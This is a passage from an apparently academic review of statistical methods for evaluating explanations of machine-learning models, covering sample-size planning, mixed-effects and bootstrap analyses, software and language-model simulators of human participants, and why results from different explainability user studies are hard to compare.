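Suppose 20 people edit 40 cases each and flip 40% of them. If the 800 responses were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

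1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 800) ≈ 3.4 percentage points.

Responses from the same person are not independent. Someone who has misunderstood the explanation will get many cases wrong for the same reason, so that person's fortieth response adds less information than a first response from somebody new.

The within-person correlation measures how alike one person's responses are. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a formula for adjusting the sample size in studies of students who are taught in groups, and it applies equally to trials grouped by person:

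design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation and *m* is the number of trials per person. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 39 = 4.9. Dividing 800 by 4.9 gives an effective sample of about 163 responses, and the margin of error grows to 7.5 points.

| Within-person correlation | Effective number of responses | Margin of error around 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 3.4 points |
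| 0.05 | 271 | 5.8 points |
| 0.1 | 163 | 7.5 points |
| 0.2 | 91 | 10.1 points |
| 1 | 20 | 21.5 points |

In the last row, each person either flips every case or flips none, so there are really only 20 observations.

More trials per person can't make up for too few people. With a correlation of 0.1, doubling the trials to 80 per person reduces the margin only from 7.5 to 7.2 points, while doubling the number of people reduces it to 5.3. Even with unlimited trials, 20 people would provide no more information than 200 independent responses.

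### Variation between cases

Responses to the same case are also alike, because some cases are easy and others are hard. Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about the model's behaviour in general, not about the 40 cases they happened to pick. An analysis that ignores variation between cases can't support such conclusions.

Brain-imaging researchers have made the same mistake with the pictures and words they show participants. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* found that accounting for variation between these items often cut standardised effects by half or more. The reduction may be smaller in an editing study where all groups see the same cases, because a hard case lowers every group's score. But an explanation can help with some cases and not others, and that variation doesn't cancel out when the groups are compared.

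### Mixed-effects logistic regression

A mixed-effects logistic regression accounts for people and cases together. It models the probability *p* that a certain person flips a certain case:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*E* + *u* + *v*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. *E* is 1 if the person received an explanation and 0 otherwise, so β₁ is the explanation's effect. The term *u* is higher for people who are better at the task, and *v* is higher for easier cases. Both are random effects, which means the analysis treats these people and cases as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies.

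If β₀ is −0.85 and β₁ is 0.65, a typical person on a typical case succeeds 30% of the time without an explanation and 45% with one. For a weak participant with *u* = −1, the explanation raises the success rate only from about 14% to 23%, although β₁ is the same. Readers will find β₁ hard to interpret, so the researcher should convert it to percentage points by averaging the predicted difference over people and cases.

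The explanation's effect may also vary. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured how well 128 people felt they understood charts about AI models, with and without written explanations. The effect varied between people by about as much as its average size, and a substantial minority reported no improvement or a decline. Although these were ratings rather than test scores, an explanation's effect on editing could vary just as much. A researcher can allow for this with random slopes, which let β₁ differ from case to case and, in a within-participants study, from person to person.

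*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) analysed classification accuracy using logistic regressions with random effects for both participants and cases, while Rawshan and colleagues used a linear model with a random effect for participants only. A linear model can predict impossible values, such as an accuracy below 0%, but this is a minor concern when scores are between 27% and 44%. Omitting the random effect for cases is more serious, because the advantage of weights on wine may be less certain for new wines than the reported *p*-value suggests.

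Arora and colleagues' equation has a random effect for the five cohorts but none for individual participants. If they applied it to single reviews rather than to each participant's average, their intervals for the explanations' effects could be too narrow.

### The bootstrap over people and cases

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. For an editing study with two groups, it works like this:

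1. Draw as many people as there are in each group, at random and with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 40 cases in the same way, and use the same draw for both groups.
3. Count each response once for every time its person and its case appear together. If a person appears twice and a case three times, that response counts six times.
4. Calculate the difference in accuracy between the groups.
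5. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

Hase and Bansal resampled both people and cases, which is partly why their intervals are so wide. No bootstrap is exact for this kind of data, according to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), but resampling people and cases separately tends to overstate the uncertainty only slightly. Humphrey and Swingley (2018), in *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects*, consider resampling both too conservative in practice and resample only whichever group has more members. Resampling both is safer if the conclusions should hold for new people and new cases.

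The bootstrap needs fewer assumptions than the regression and estimates the effect directly in percentage points. The regression handles missing trials better and can include other factors, such as the order of the tasks. If the two estimates differ substantially, the sample may be too small for either method to be reliable.

### Planning the sample size

To plan a study, the researcher first decides on the smallest effect worth detecting. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected accuracies without and with the explanation, the number of independent responses needed in each group is approximately

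*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The constant 7.84 gives the study an 80% chance of finding a real effect of this size at *p* < .05. The researcher then multiplies by the design effect and divides by the number of trials per person. The table assumes 40 trials and a within-person correlation of 0.1:

| Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Independent responses per group | People per group |
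|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 160 | 20 |
| 30% | 40% | 353 | 44 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,372 | 169 |

Detecting an effect of 5 points instead of 10 takes nearly four times as many people. Doubling the number of trials to 80 per person hardly helps, since detecting a 10-point effect would still take 40 people per group. If 47% of people fail a screening test, the researcher has to test about 83 people to get 44 who pass.

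These numbers are a minimum, because the formula ignores variation between cases. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) recommends simulation. The researcher puts plausible values from a pilot study or published data into the regression equation, uses it to generate many sets of artificial responses, analyses each set as planned and counts how often the effect is significant. If the effect is significant in fewer than 80% of the sets, the researcher adds people or cases and tries again.

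Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, suggest at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example from 40 people and 40 items. Their advice to count items as well as people also applies to editing, though the figure doesn't carry over directly because each editing response is only a success or a failure. If an explanation helps with some cases much more than others, recruiting more people to edit the same ten cases will soon stop improving the estimate, and the study will need more cases.

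## Software in place of human participants

Under the assumptions used above, detecting a 10-point effect requires 44 people per group, so comparing four explanations with a control group requires 220 people. Software can answer the same questions in minutes, so researchers have tried to use it in place of participants, or at least to choose which explanations to test on people.

Software may match people's accuracy, or it may only rank explanations in the same order. Suppose people flip the model's prediction in 45% of cases when shown weights and 30% when shown rules. Software that flips 95% and 70% ranks the two explanations correctly but greatly overestimates people's accuracy. It could still help a researcher decide which explanation to test first, but not estimate how well people understand the model.

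### Agents trained on explanations

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained a separate machine-learning model, which they call an agent, for each kind of explanation. They gave each agent what a participant would see, in numerical form, along with the correct answers to some training questions, then tested it on new questions. A high score means the explanation contains the information needed to answer, though people may not be able to extract it.

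In their counterfactual task, the agent predicted whether the model's output would rise if a certain attribute increased. Different questions could involve different models, so that the agent couldn't just memorise one model's behaviour. The researchers gave the same task to 80 people, 20 for each explanation, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 without.

| Explanation | Agent, 4 training examples | Agent, 1,000 training examples | People (95% interval) |
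|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 92.9% | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| SHAP | 56.3% | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| GAM | 56.0% | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| None | 52.1% | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |

(SHAP divides a prediction among the attributes according to how much each contributed. A GAM, or generalised additive model, adds up a separate effect for each attribute.)

The agents correctly identified LIME as the explanation that would help people. LIME's weights estimate how the output changes when an attribute changes, so the sign of a weight is nearly enough to answer the question. An agent could learn this from four examples. Only some people learned it, which is why their scores varied so much.

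The agents were less informative about SHAP. A positive SHAP score means that an attribute's current value pushed the output up, not that a higher value would push it up further. Some people who saw SHAP scores may have confused these two meanings, since their interval lies entirely below 50%, although they didn't do significantly worse than people without explanations. The agents stayed above 50%, so their scores gave no indication that SHAP might mislead people.

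Chen and colleagues also trained agents on the forward simulation task from Hase and Bansal's study. With 16 training examples, the agents scored 94.2% with LIME, 89.2% with Anchor and 82.3% without an explanation. People in that study scored 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7%, respectively. The order is the same, but the human scores have margins of error of 7 to 9 points, so the true order for people is uncertain.

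The researchers recommend using their agents only to screen explanations before a user study, and warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people. An agent that reaches 99.7% where people reach 69.4% can't be used to estimate the human score.

### Simulating people who can learn only simple rules

An agent with limits closer to a person's might be a better guide to how people perform. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) used a decision tree with at most two levels because they assumed people can't learn more complicated logic in one session. The tree learned from ten examples and rounded every number to one significant figure.

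They used it to compare properties of explanations rather than to compare existing methods such as LIME. A faithful explanation closely reproduces the model's output around a case, a robust one changes little between similar cases, and a sparse one mentions few attributes. In the human version of the counterfactual task, participants read an alien's medical measurements, saw one of them change and said whether the alien's risk score had gone up or down.

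The risk score followed a general trend with small waves on top. The simulation predicted that robust explanations would help most, because they describe the trend. A faithful explanation describes the slope of the nearest wave, which may point the wrong way for larger changes in a measurement.

The researchers tested such predictions on the 156 of 287 recruits who passed comprehension checks, with a median of ten people per condition. The simulation had predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations across all tasks. Seven were significant among all participants, and none in the opposite direction. Among the top-scoring half of each group, 13 of the 17 were significant, including all five in the counterfactual task.

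The 13 are weaker support than they seem. If everyone in one group scores 20 out of 30, and half of another group scores 10 and the other half 30, both groups average 20, but the top half of the first scores 20 and the top half of the second scores 30. Nofshin and colleagues also deliberately included test questions that the simulated user had answered correctly with the explanation it favoured and incorrectly with others. This gave a small study a better chance of finding the predicted effects, but the results provide little evidence of how often the simulation would be right on ordinary questions.

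Both teams asked only for the direction of a change. For the loan applicant with a sum of 4, raising credit history from 2 to 3 raises the sum, so a participant who predicts a rise is correct even though the applicant still needs a sum of 8. Software that matches people on questions about direction may not match them when the task is to cross a threshold or to come up with the edit.

### A simulated participant that forgets and saves time

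The simulated edits of wines and mushrooms described earlier came from CoXAM, a model of human thinking that Rawshan and colleagues built to explain their participants' behaviour. It has a memory, the editing strategies that students reported in the interviews, and a controller that chooses among those strategies.

CoXAM stores each weight, and each part of a decision tree, as a separate memory. Its ability to recall one depends on the memory's activation:

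activation = ln(Σ *t*ⱼ^−0.5) − mismatches + noise

Here *t*ⱼ is the time since the *j*th use of the memory, and "mismatches" counts the ways in which the memory differs from what CoXAM is trying to recall. Recall fails if the activation is below a threshold. Suppose CoXAM used the weight for alcohol 10 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago. Ignoring noise, the activation is ln(0.316 + 0.1), or −0.88. For a weight used only once, 100 seconds ago, the activation is −2.30. With a threshold of −1.5, CoXAM would recall the weight for alcohol but not the other weight.

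The controller prefers strategies that are likely to succeed, but it also counts the cost of time:

value = probability of success − γ × expected time

The number γ is larger for people who are less willing to spend time. Suppose working out an edit from the weights takes 12 seconds and succeeds half the time, while repeating an old edit takes 2 seconds and succeeds a quarter of the time. If γ is 0.01 per second, calculating is worth 0.38 and repeating 0.23, so CoXAM calculates. If γ is 0.03, the values are 0.14 and 0.19, so it repeats the old edit. The controller is a neural network trained on four other datasets to roughly estimate how well each strategy works and how long it takes.

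Rawshan and colleagues compared CoXAM's accuracy with people's in 12 conditions, which combined the two datasets, three groups (weights, rules or a mixture) and whether the explanation was on the screen. CoXAM matched people much more closely in forward simulation, with a correlation of .91 and a typical error of 1.8 percentage points, than in the editing task, where the correlation was .72 and the typical error was 5.49 points.

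A correlation of .72 means CoXAM's scores account for about half of the variation in human editing accuracy between conditions. If its errors in two conditions are independent, its estimate of the difference in accuracy between those conditions will typically be off by about 7.8 points (5.49 × √2). CoXAM could therefore detect a gap as large as the one between weights and rules on wine, but not a gap of 5 points.

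These figures also describe the same people the researchers used to fit CoXAM. For each participant, they fitted the recall threshold, γ and the margin by which edits overshoot a boundary to that person's editing trials. They matched the attributes people chose and the sizes of their edits, not their success rates, so the match in accuracy wasn't automatic. But a researcher with a new explanation and no participants would have to get these three values from somewhere else. A harder test would be to fit CoXAM to the wine trials and use it to predict the mushroom results.

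CoXAM should also predict people's choices better than simpler methods do. One baseline picks attributes in proportion to their importance in the network. For people who had practised with rules on wine, CoXAM assigned a typical probability of 41% to the attribute a participant chose, compared with 35% for the baseline and 17% for random choice. For people who had practised with weights on wine, CoXAM's lead was smaller, at 27% to 24%.

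The published comparison for counterfactual simulation doesn't penalise CoXAM for its three fitted parameters, although the comparison for forward simulation does. With the same penalty, the simpler baseline would beat CoXAM in four of the six combinations of dataset and explanation. If the penalty excludes the margin, a parameter that affects only the size of an edit, CoXAM stays narrowly ahead in all six.

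The simulated participant had an advantage over the real ones, who received no feedback while editing. Its controller's reward depends on whether an edit actually flips the network's output, and the controller tracks each strategy's success rate. Rawshan and colleagues recommend CoXAM for forming hypotheses and finding likely causes of failure, but say that user studies remain essential.

### Language models as predictors

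Researchers can give a language model the same instructions and explanations they would give a person, so it needs no special training for the task. Researchers now often use one language model to predict another's answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* introduced the approach that most of this work builds on, which includes two measures of explanation quality.

Suppose a language model answers that salmon can breathe underwater because all sea animals have gills. A reader would infer that the model will also answer that whales can breathe underwater. For each follow-up question like this, the reader, who may be a person or another language model, either infers the model's answer or decides that the explanation doesn't give enough information to infer it.

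Precision is the share of these inferences that match the model's real answers. If the model says that whales can't breathe underwater, precision falls. Generality measures how varied the questions are that the explanation settles:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

An explanation about all sea animals has higher generality than one about the gills of salmon. Studies should measure both generality and precision because an explanation can achieve high precision by settling only a few nearly identical questions.

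Precision doesn't measure how much the explanation contributed. A precision of 90% is unimpressive if a reader could have predicted 85% of the answers without the explanation. Later studies therefore ask for predictions both with and without it.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* used a weaker and a stronger language model as judges, alongside human participants. The models being explained answered yes-or-no questions that require some factual reasoning. Researchers then altered the questions, for example by replacing a key word or changing "all" to "some", and the judges predicted the models' new answers. The human participants predicted answers for 50 questions, each with seven altered versions.

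Explanations improved accuracy for people and for both judges, but the weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one about 15. When the researchers added background facts to the question, the stronger judge was right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker one, so it had less room to improve.

The judges' accuracy of 40.5% on yes-or-no questions is probably below the 50% expected from guessing because they could decline to infer an answer, which counts against their overall accuracy. Suppose a judge answers 50% of the questions when it has no explanation and 90% when it has one, and 80% of its answers are correct in both cases. Its overall accuracy rises from 40% to 72%, although its answers are no more reliable. People guessed on every trial, so their gains may not be comparable with the judges'.

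### Whether the explanation is about the model or the question

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared explanations based on feature weights with reasons the models wrote themselves. Three language models answered questions about short passages. A fourth, the judge, predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

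| Explanation of the first answer | Gain across the three models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential parts of the text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

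Step-by-step reasoning seems to help the judge far more than anything else does. Reasoning from one model, Llama, raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting those of the other two models. About three quarters of the benefit therefore didn't depend on whose reasoning it was.

In one example, the judge can see from the model's reasoning that the passage doesn't refer to an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The question of when that office was founded therefore has no answer in the passage, and knowing this helps the judge predict the answers of any model that reads carefully. The remaining 6 points or so are a better estimate of what the reasoning reveals about Llama in particular.

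*Quality Without Usefulness* tested written explanations of a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use from tabular data. Language models turned the forecast's SHAP scores into prose. The researchers then changed the three most influential attributes, and two language-model judges predicted whether the forecast would be higher, lower or about the same.

The judges were right 53.3% of the time with the SHAP scores alone and 57.9% when they also had the prose. The difference wasn't significant (*p* = .27), but the study was too small to rule out a gain of more than 10 points. Both figures are well above the 33.3% expected from random guessing, but a judge that always answered "higher" would have scored 46.7%, since that was correct for 28 of the 60 cases.

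In another of its experiments, the judges estimated how large the forecast's error was. In some trials, they saw an explanation that a language model had written for a different week. Accuracy was 47.9% with the right explanation, 45.8% with the wrong one and 45.0% with none, and these differences were not statistically significant. The judges were slightly more confident when they had an explanation, and the wrong-week trials let the researchers check whether this came from the content or just from having more to read. Confidence rose by a similar amount with either explanation, which suggests that the content was not the cause.

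### Simulators that skip or believe the explanation

Language models often know the subject so well that they hardly need an explanation to make their predictions. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how text classifiers would label new texts. This is forward simulation, but in counterfactual simulation a language model could also rely on its knowledge of the subject, instead of the explanation, to predict the labels of edited texts.

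As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50%. But simulators that received only a task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any examples of its behaviour, perhaps because the same texts are hard for both to classify.

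Adding explanations changed the simulators' scores little. In one comparison, the classifier sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation associated dentists with "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed scholarship and professors as evidence against the label. Simulators scored 71.2% with either explanation. Telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

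Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" stops simulators from solving the task directly, but explanations can then leak the hidden names. Poché and colleagues added an explanation that only named the hidden class, such as "surgeon". It beat every other concept-based explanation, even though it conveys nothing about how the classifier decides. They recommend including this kind of explanation as a baseline, using more cases that the classifier gets wrong, and using several language models as simulators.

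Other simulators have the opposite problem of relying on wrong explanations. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour by language models and tested its causes by editing the prompts. For example, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after an edit renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

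The researchers used the results of such experiments to train two language models to explain their own behaviour. Five other language models, acting as simulators, then read a transcript, with or without the explanation, and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The explanations didn't help the simulators before this training, but afterwards they made the weaker simulators more accurate and the stronger ones less accurate.

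Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to confident and specific claims that were often wrong. A separate test of the smaller trained model supports their account. The model's explanation attributed its verdict to the user's stated opinion 84% of the time when the opinion had changed the verdict, and 82% of the time when the opinion had made little or no difference. A strong simulator could already predict well from the transcript, so relying on such an explanation could reduce its accuracy more than a weak simulator's.

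The choice of simulator can therefore make the same explanation appear very helpful or harmful. It isn't obvious which simulator people would resemble. A person may have as little knowledge of language models as a weak simulator, yet a misleading explanation may affect their predictions as much as it affects a strong simulator's.

### Who makes the edits

Nearly all of this software does edit prediction, in some cases predicting only the direction of change. CoXAM is the exception, and it works only with tables with a few attributes. None of the language-model studies above has people edit a prompt to change a model's answer.

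An AI agent edited the prompts in the study by Karvonen and colleagues, but it wasn't standing in for a participant. It ran 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour and saw every result, as a participant with live output would. The researchers' rule for deciding when an edit had worked would suit a study with people. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points over repeated runs, and as leaving it unchanged if the frequency moved by at most 15.

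Editing would also give a language model new ways to succeed without the explanation. Suppose a model edits applications that the bank in the loan example has refused. The model already associates high incomes with loan approval, so it sets income to 10 and gets all 515 applicants approved.

### What a substitute has to pass

Running the test without the explanation would reveal this, because the language model would score 100% either way. As with a human control group, only the explanation should differ between the two runs. If the score is close to 100% without an explanation, the test needs harder cases or less familiar attributes.

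Giving the software a misleading explanation shows whether it uses what the explanation says. For example, the researcher could tell it that the bank prefers applicants with high debts. A person who trusted this would raise the applicant's debt and fail. If the misleading explanation lowers people's accuracy from 45% to 20% while the software keeps raising income and succeeding, the software isn't responding to explanations as people do. An explanation of a different case or model is a milder control that helps separate information about the model from general hints about the task.

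The software also needs calibrating against a human sample, with people and software working on the same cases under the same conditions. The researcher can then use the human results to correct the software's score:

corrected accuracy = software's accuracy on all cases + (people's accuracy − software's accuracy) on the shared cases

Suppose the software flips 60% of 400 cases. People edit 40 of the 400 and flip 41%, while the software flips 64% of the same 40. The corrected accuracy is 60 + (41 − 64) = 37%. This is below 41% because the 40 shared cases were slightly easier for the software than the rest, and the correction assumes they were easier for people too.

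This correction can make the estimate less precise. If success rates vary as much from case to case for people as for software, the correction improves precision only when the correlation between the two across cases is above about 0.5. CoXAM's correlation of .72 doesn't show whether this threshold is met, because it was calculated across whole conditions rather than cases. The correction also can't remove the uncertainty from testing only a few people.

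A researcher also cannot assume that a correction for one explanation will work for another. In the results from Chen and colleagues, agents with 1,000 training examples outscored people by 12 points without an explanation, 23 with SHAP and 30 with LIME. Subtracting the 12-point gap from the agent's score with LIME would have predicted a human accuracy of 88%, but people scored 69%. Researchers therefore have to test people with every explanation whose score they want to report.

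## Comparing results from different studies

Researchers disagree about whether people understand rules or feature weights better. In the wine and mushroom study, people did better with weights than with rules when editing wines, but there was no difference for mushrooms. Seven years earlier, Slack and colleagues had found that people did much better with decision trees, which are sets of rules, than with logistic regressions, which are lists of weights. Rawshan and colleagues reviewed these and other results and concluded that no kind of explanation is always best. That may be true, but the studies differ so much in design that their results could conflict even if one kind were always better.

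### The evidence for decision trees

Slack and colleagues paid 1,000 people $3.50 each to work with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They analysed the answers of the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and said they had made a full effort. The data were synthetic and the attributes were named with letters, so prior knowledge could not help participants.

For each model, participants first worked out the output for one case. They followed the decision tree as a flow chart. For the regression, they used a worksheet to multiply each attribute by its weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. The neural network required several such worksheets. Participants then did an edit-prediction task, in which they saw the same case with one attribute changed and gave the new output. Half of the changes flipped the output, so guessing would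 give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Correct on the original case | Correct on the edited case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% |

The 15-point gap between the tree and the regression on edited cases is far too large to be due to chance, but the display may have caused some of it. For the edited case, participants could follow the tree again. With the regression, they saw their earlier calculations, including any mistakes, but had no blank worksheet for redoing them. They could have adjusted the earlier total instead, since raising an attribute with a weight of 0.2 by 10 raises the total by 2, but they had to think of this shortcut themselves.

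The worksheet also required participants to calculate 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)) and check whether the result was above 0.5. This step was unnecessary because the result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above 0. Rawshan and colleagues asked people only whether the total was positive. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not have understood the worksheets.

### Why the studies may disagree

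The most obvious difference between the two studies is the task. Slack and colleagues asked participants to make predictions, while Rawshan and colleagues' wine result comes from asking participants to make edits. When Rawshan and colleagues also asked for predictions, with the explanation on the screen, participants did 13 points better with rules than with weights on the mushroom data. The two studies therefore agree more closely when their tasks are more similar.

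Whether participants have to rely on memory also affects their accuracy. Participants in the study by Slack and colleagues always had the model in front of them. In the wine study, people who predicted without seeing the explanation were right 72.3% of the time if they had practised with weights and 63.9% if they had practised with rules. This may be because rules are harder to remember, even if they are easier to read.

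The studies also used trees differently. Slack and colleagues showed people a tree that was the model itself, so anyone who followed it correctly got the right answer. The wine tree was a surrogate for a neural network, so an edit that satisfied the tree could still fail on the network.

Other studies cited in the debate provide less evidence than they seem to. Arora and colleagues found that weights helped people edit hotel reviews, but they compared people who saw weights with people who saw no explanation, and none of their groups saw rules. Hase and Bansal found that, on income records, LIME's weights raised combined accuracy on forward simulation and edit prediction by 11.3 percentage points, and Anchor's rules raised it by 5.0. The difference of about 6 points has a margin of error of roughly 12. On film reviews, the gains were 1.0 points with weights and 1.7 with rules.

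An earlier study of Anchor favoured rules over feature weights, but Hase and Bansal point out that it didn't require a prediction for every case. This can make a narrow rule look good. Suppose a rule covers 30% of cases and people who use it are right on 95% of those. If they may skip the rest, they score 95%. If they have to guess the rest, with 50% accuracy, they score 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50%, or 63.5%. Feature weights that let people predict every case with 75% accuracy would therefore score lower than the rule when skipping is allowed, but higher when every case needs a prediction.

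The result can depend on which question researchers ask about the same explanation. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people several kinds of explanation of a logistic regression or a decision tree. Participants were better at recognising what they could learn from feature importance than from a description of the model's architecture or a counterfactual explanation. But they were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from feature importance.

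### Three results that can't be ranked

The table compares the four studies at the centre of the debate.

| Study | Task version | Permitted edit | Output used for scoring | Explanation visible at test | Feedback | Chance rate reported | Ceiling reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | Edit prediction | Researchers changed one attribute | Model's | Yes | None described | Yes (50%) | Not needed |
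| Hase and Bansal | Edit prediction | A program changed up to five words or three attributes | Model's | Yes, in the second round | None on edited cases | Yes (50%) | Not needed |
| Arora and colleagues | Editing | Participants reworded a review without changing the guest's experience | Model's | No | Live output | No | No |
| Rawshan and colleagues | Editing | Participants changed one attribute as little as possible | Model's, not the surrogate's | In half of the trials | None while editing | No | No |

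(Edit prediction doesn't need a separate ceiling because every question has a right answer, so a perfect participant would score 100%.)

The best-known results from the last three studies are a 9.5-point gain with Prototype, 31.6% of hotel reviews flipped with the cue words, and 43.6% of wines flipped with weights. The first is a difference between two accuracies, while the other two are accuracies.

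Converting the results to the same kind of number doesn't help much, because the ranking depends on which kind is used. Adding Prototype's gain of 9.6 points to its baseline of 63.1% gives an accuracy of 72.7%, which puts it first and the hotel result last. But the hotel result is about 19 points higher than that of the group without explanations, a larger gain than Prototype's. The wine study has no gain to compare, because everyone in it practised with an explanation.

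The adjusted score measures how far a result gets from the chance rate to the ceiling. It would be 0.45 for Prototype. The wine result would have the same score if its chance rate were 10% and its ceiling 85%, as imagined earlier. The hotel result would also have that score if random rewording flipped 5% of the reviews and some permitted rewording could flip 64% of them.

If every wine and review could be flipped, the scores would fall to 0.37 and 0.28. Nobody has published the numbers needed to choose between these possibilities. Even with those numbers, equal scores wouldn't mean participants understood the models equally well, because predicting the effect of an edit and thinking of an edit are different skills.

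### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers can compare raw accuracy across explanations within one study if they randomly assign people to explanations and keep the model, cases and rules the same, because the chance rate and ceiling are then the same for every group. The study by Slack and colleagues doesn't quite meet this standard as a test of explanations. The tree and the regression were different models with different sets of cases, and the tree's cases may have been easier. A survey fault also lost two of the eight tree cases for one dataset.

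Results from studies that use the same model and cases are comparable only if the studies also set the same limits on edits and give participants the same instructions, number of attempts, feedback and access to the explanation. Participants may still differ between studies, so each study should include a common condition, such as a group that sees no explanations.

Suppose one laboratory finds that people flip 44% of wines when shown weights and 30% when shown no explanation. Another laboratory uses the same wines and finds 38% with rules and 20% with no explanation. Weights have the higher accuracy, but rules have the larger gain over no explanation (18 points versus 14). Comparing gains is fairer if the no-explanation results differ only because the second laboratory's participants were worse at the task, but this assumes that an explanation adds as many points for weaker participants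 as for stronger ones.

Comparing gains is also less precise than testing weights and rules directly in one study. If each of the four percentages has a margin of error of 7.5 points, the difference between the gains has a margin of 15 points. The direct test would have a margin of 10.6 points.

No two studies in the table used the same model or cases. Readers can compare the direction of their results, such as whether participants who saw an explanation did better than the control group, but a larger number in one study doesn't mean a better explanation. A meta-analysis of many studies could test whether a design choice, such as keeping the explanation visible, tends to produce larger gains, but four studies that differ in several ways at once can't show which difference matters.

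This problem extends beyond simulation tests. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* found inconsistent results on trust, usability, understanding and task performance, and attributed them mainly to differences in evaluation methods.

### The case against a common task

Results would be easier to compare if every study used the same model, cases and editing rules, but the field is a long way from this. Srinivas notes in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that, after thousands of papers, researchers still haven't converged on gold-standard evaluations for the field's basic ideas.

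But a common task may not fit what explanations are used for. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about a paper its writer co-wrote with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, argues that explanations are a means to an end. It criticises researchers for testing explanations against every criterion they can think of that is unrelated to a particular task. An editing task with a few sliders is open to the same criticism. A doctor deciding whether to overrule a diagnosis needs to know when the model is likely to be wrong, and may never need to change its output.

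There is some evidence that general-purpose explanations don't carry over to practical work. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) reports that popular methods didn't improve people's performance on the real uses that had motivated them. It also reports that realistic studies took a lot of time, which is one reason researchers keep using simple tasks.

Users also differ in expertise. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a review of 65 user studies, sets different design goals for AI novices and data experts. The same cases could be too hard for novices and too easy for experts.

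A standard test also gives researchers something to optimize for. Rawshan and colleagues warn that evaluating explanations only by forward and counterfactual simulation could lead people to neglect other goals, such as trust and robustness. If everyone tested explanations on the same 40 wines, designers might make explanations that work only on those wines.

These are good reasons not to require one task, but studies that use different tasks can still publish enough detail for others to recompute their scores. For example, a hospital study and a loan study can both report their chance rates. Researchers who want a direct comparison can add a short shared task to their own study.

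### What researchers publish now

Surveys suggest that many studies' results would be hard to recompute, although the surveys mostly count broader problems than missing edits or model outputs. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies and found that most lacked reproducibility, a comparison with a baseline or other basic safeguards. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found that missing information about participants, unclear procedures and unspecified measures often made results hard to replicate.

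Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers from 2012 to 2022. They found that 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size, and that 68.2% drew conclusions about a broader population than the one they had studied, such as people or users in general.

The studies in the comparison table vary in how much material they share. Hase and Bansal published their code, data and models, and Arora and colleagues published their code. Slack and colleagues write that their survey and data are online, but the preprint replaces the link with a note that the address was removed for anonymity. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024) is a good example to follow because it provides the code for the model and explanations, along with the whole dataset from the experiment.

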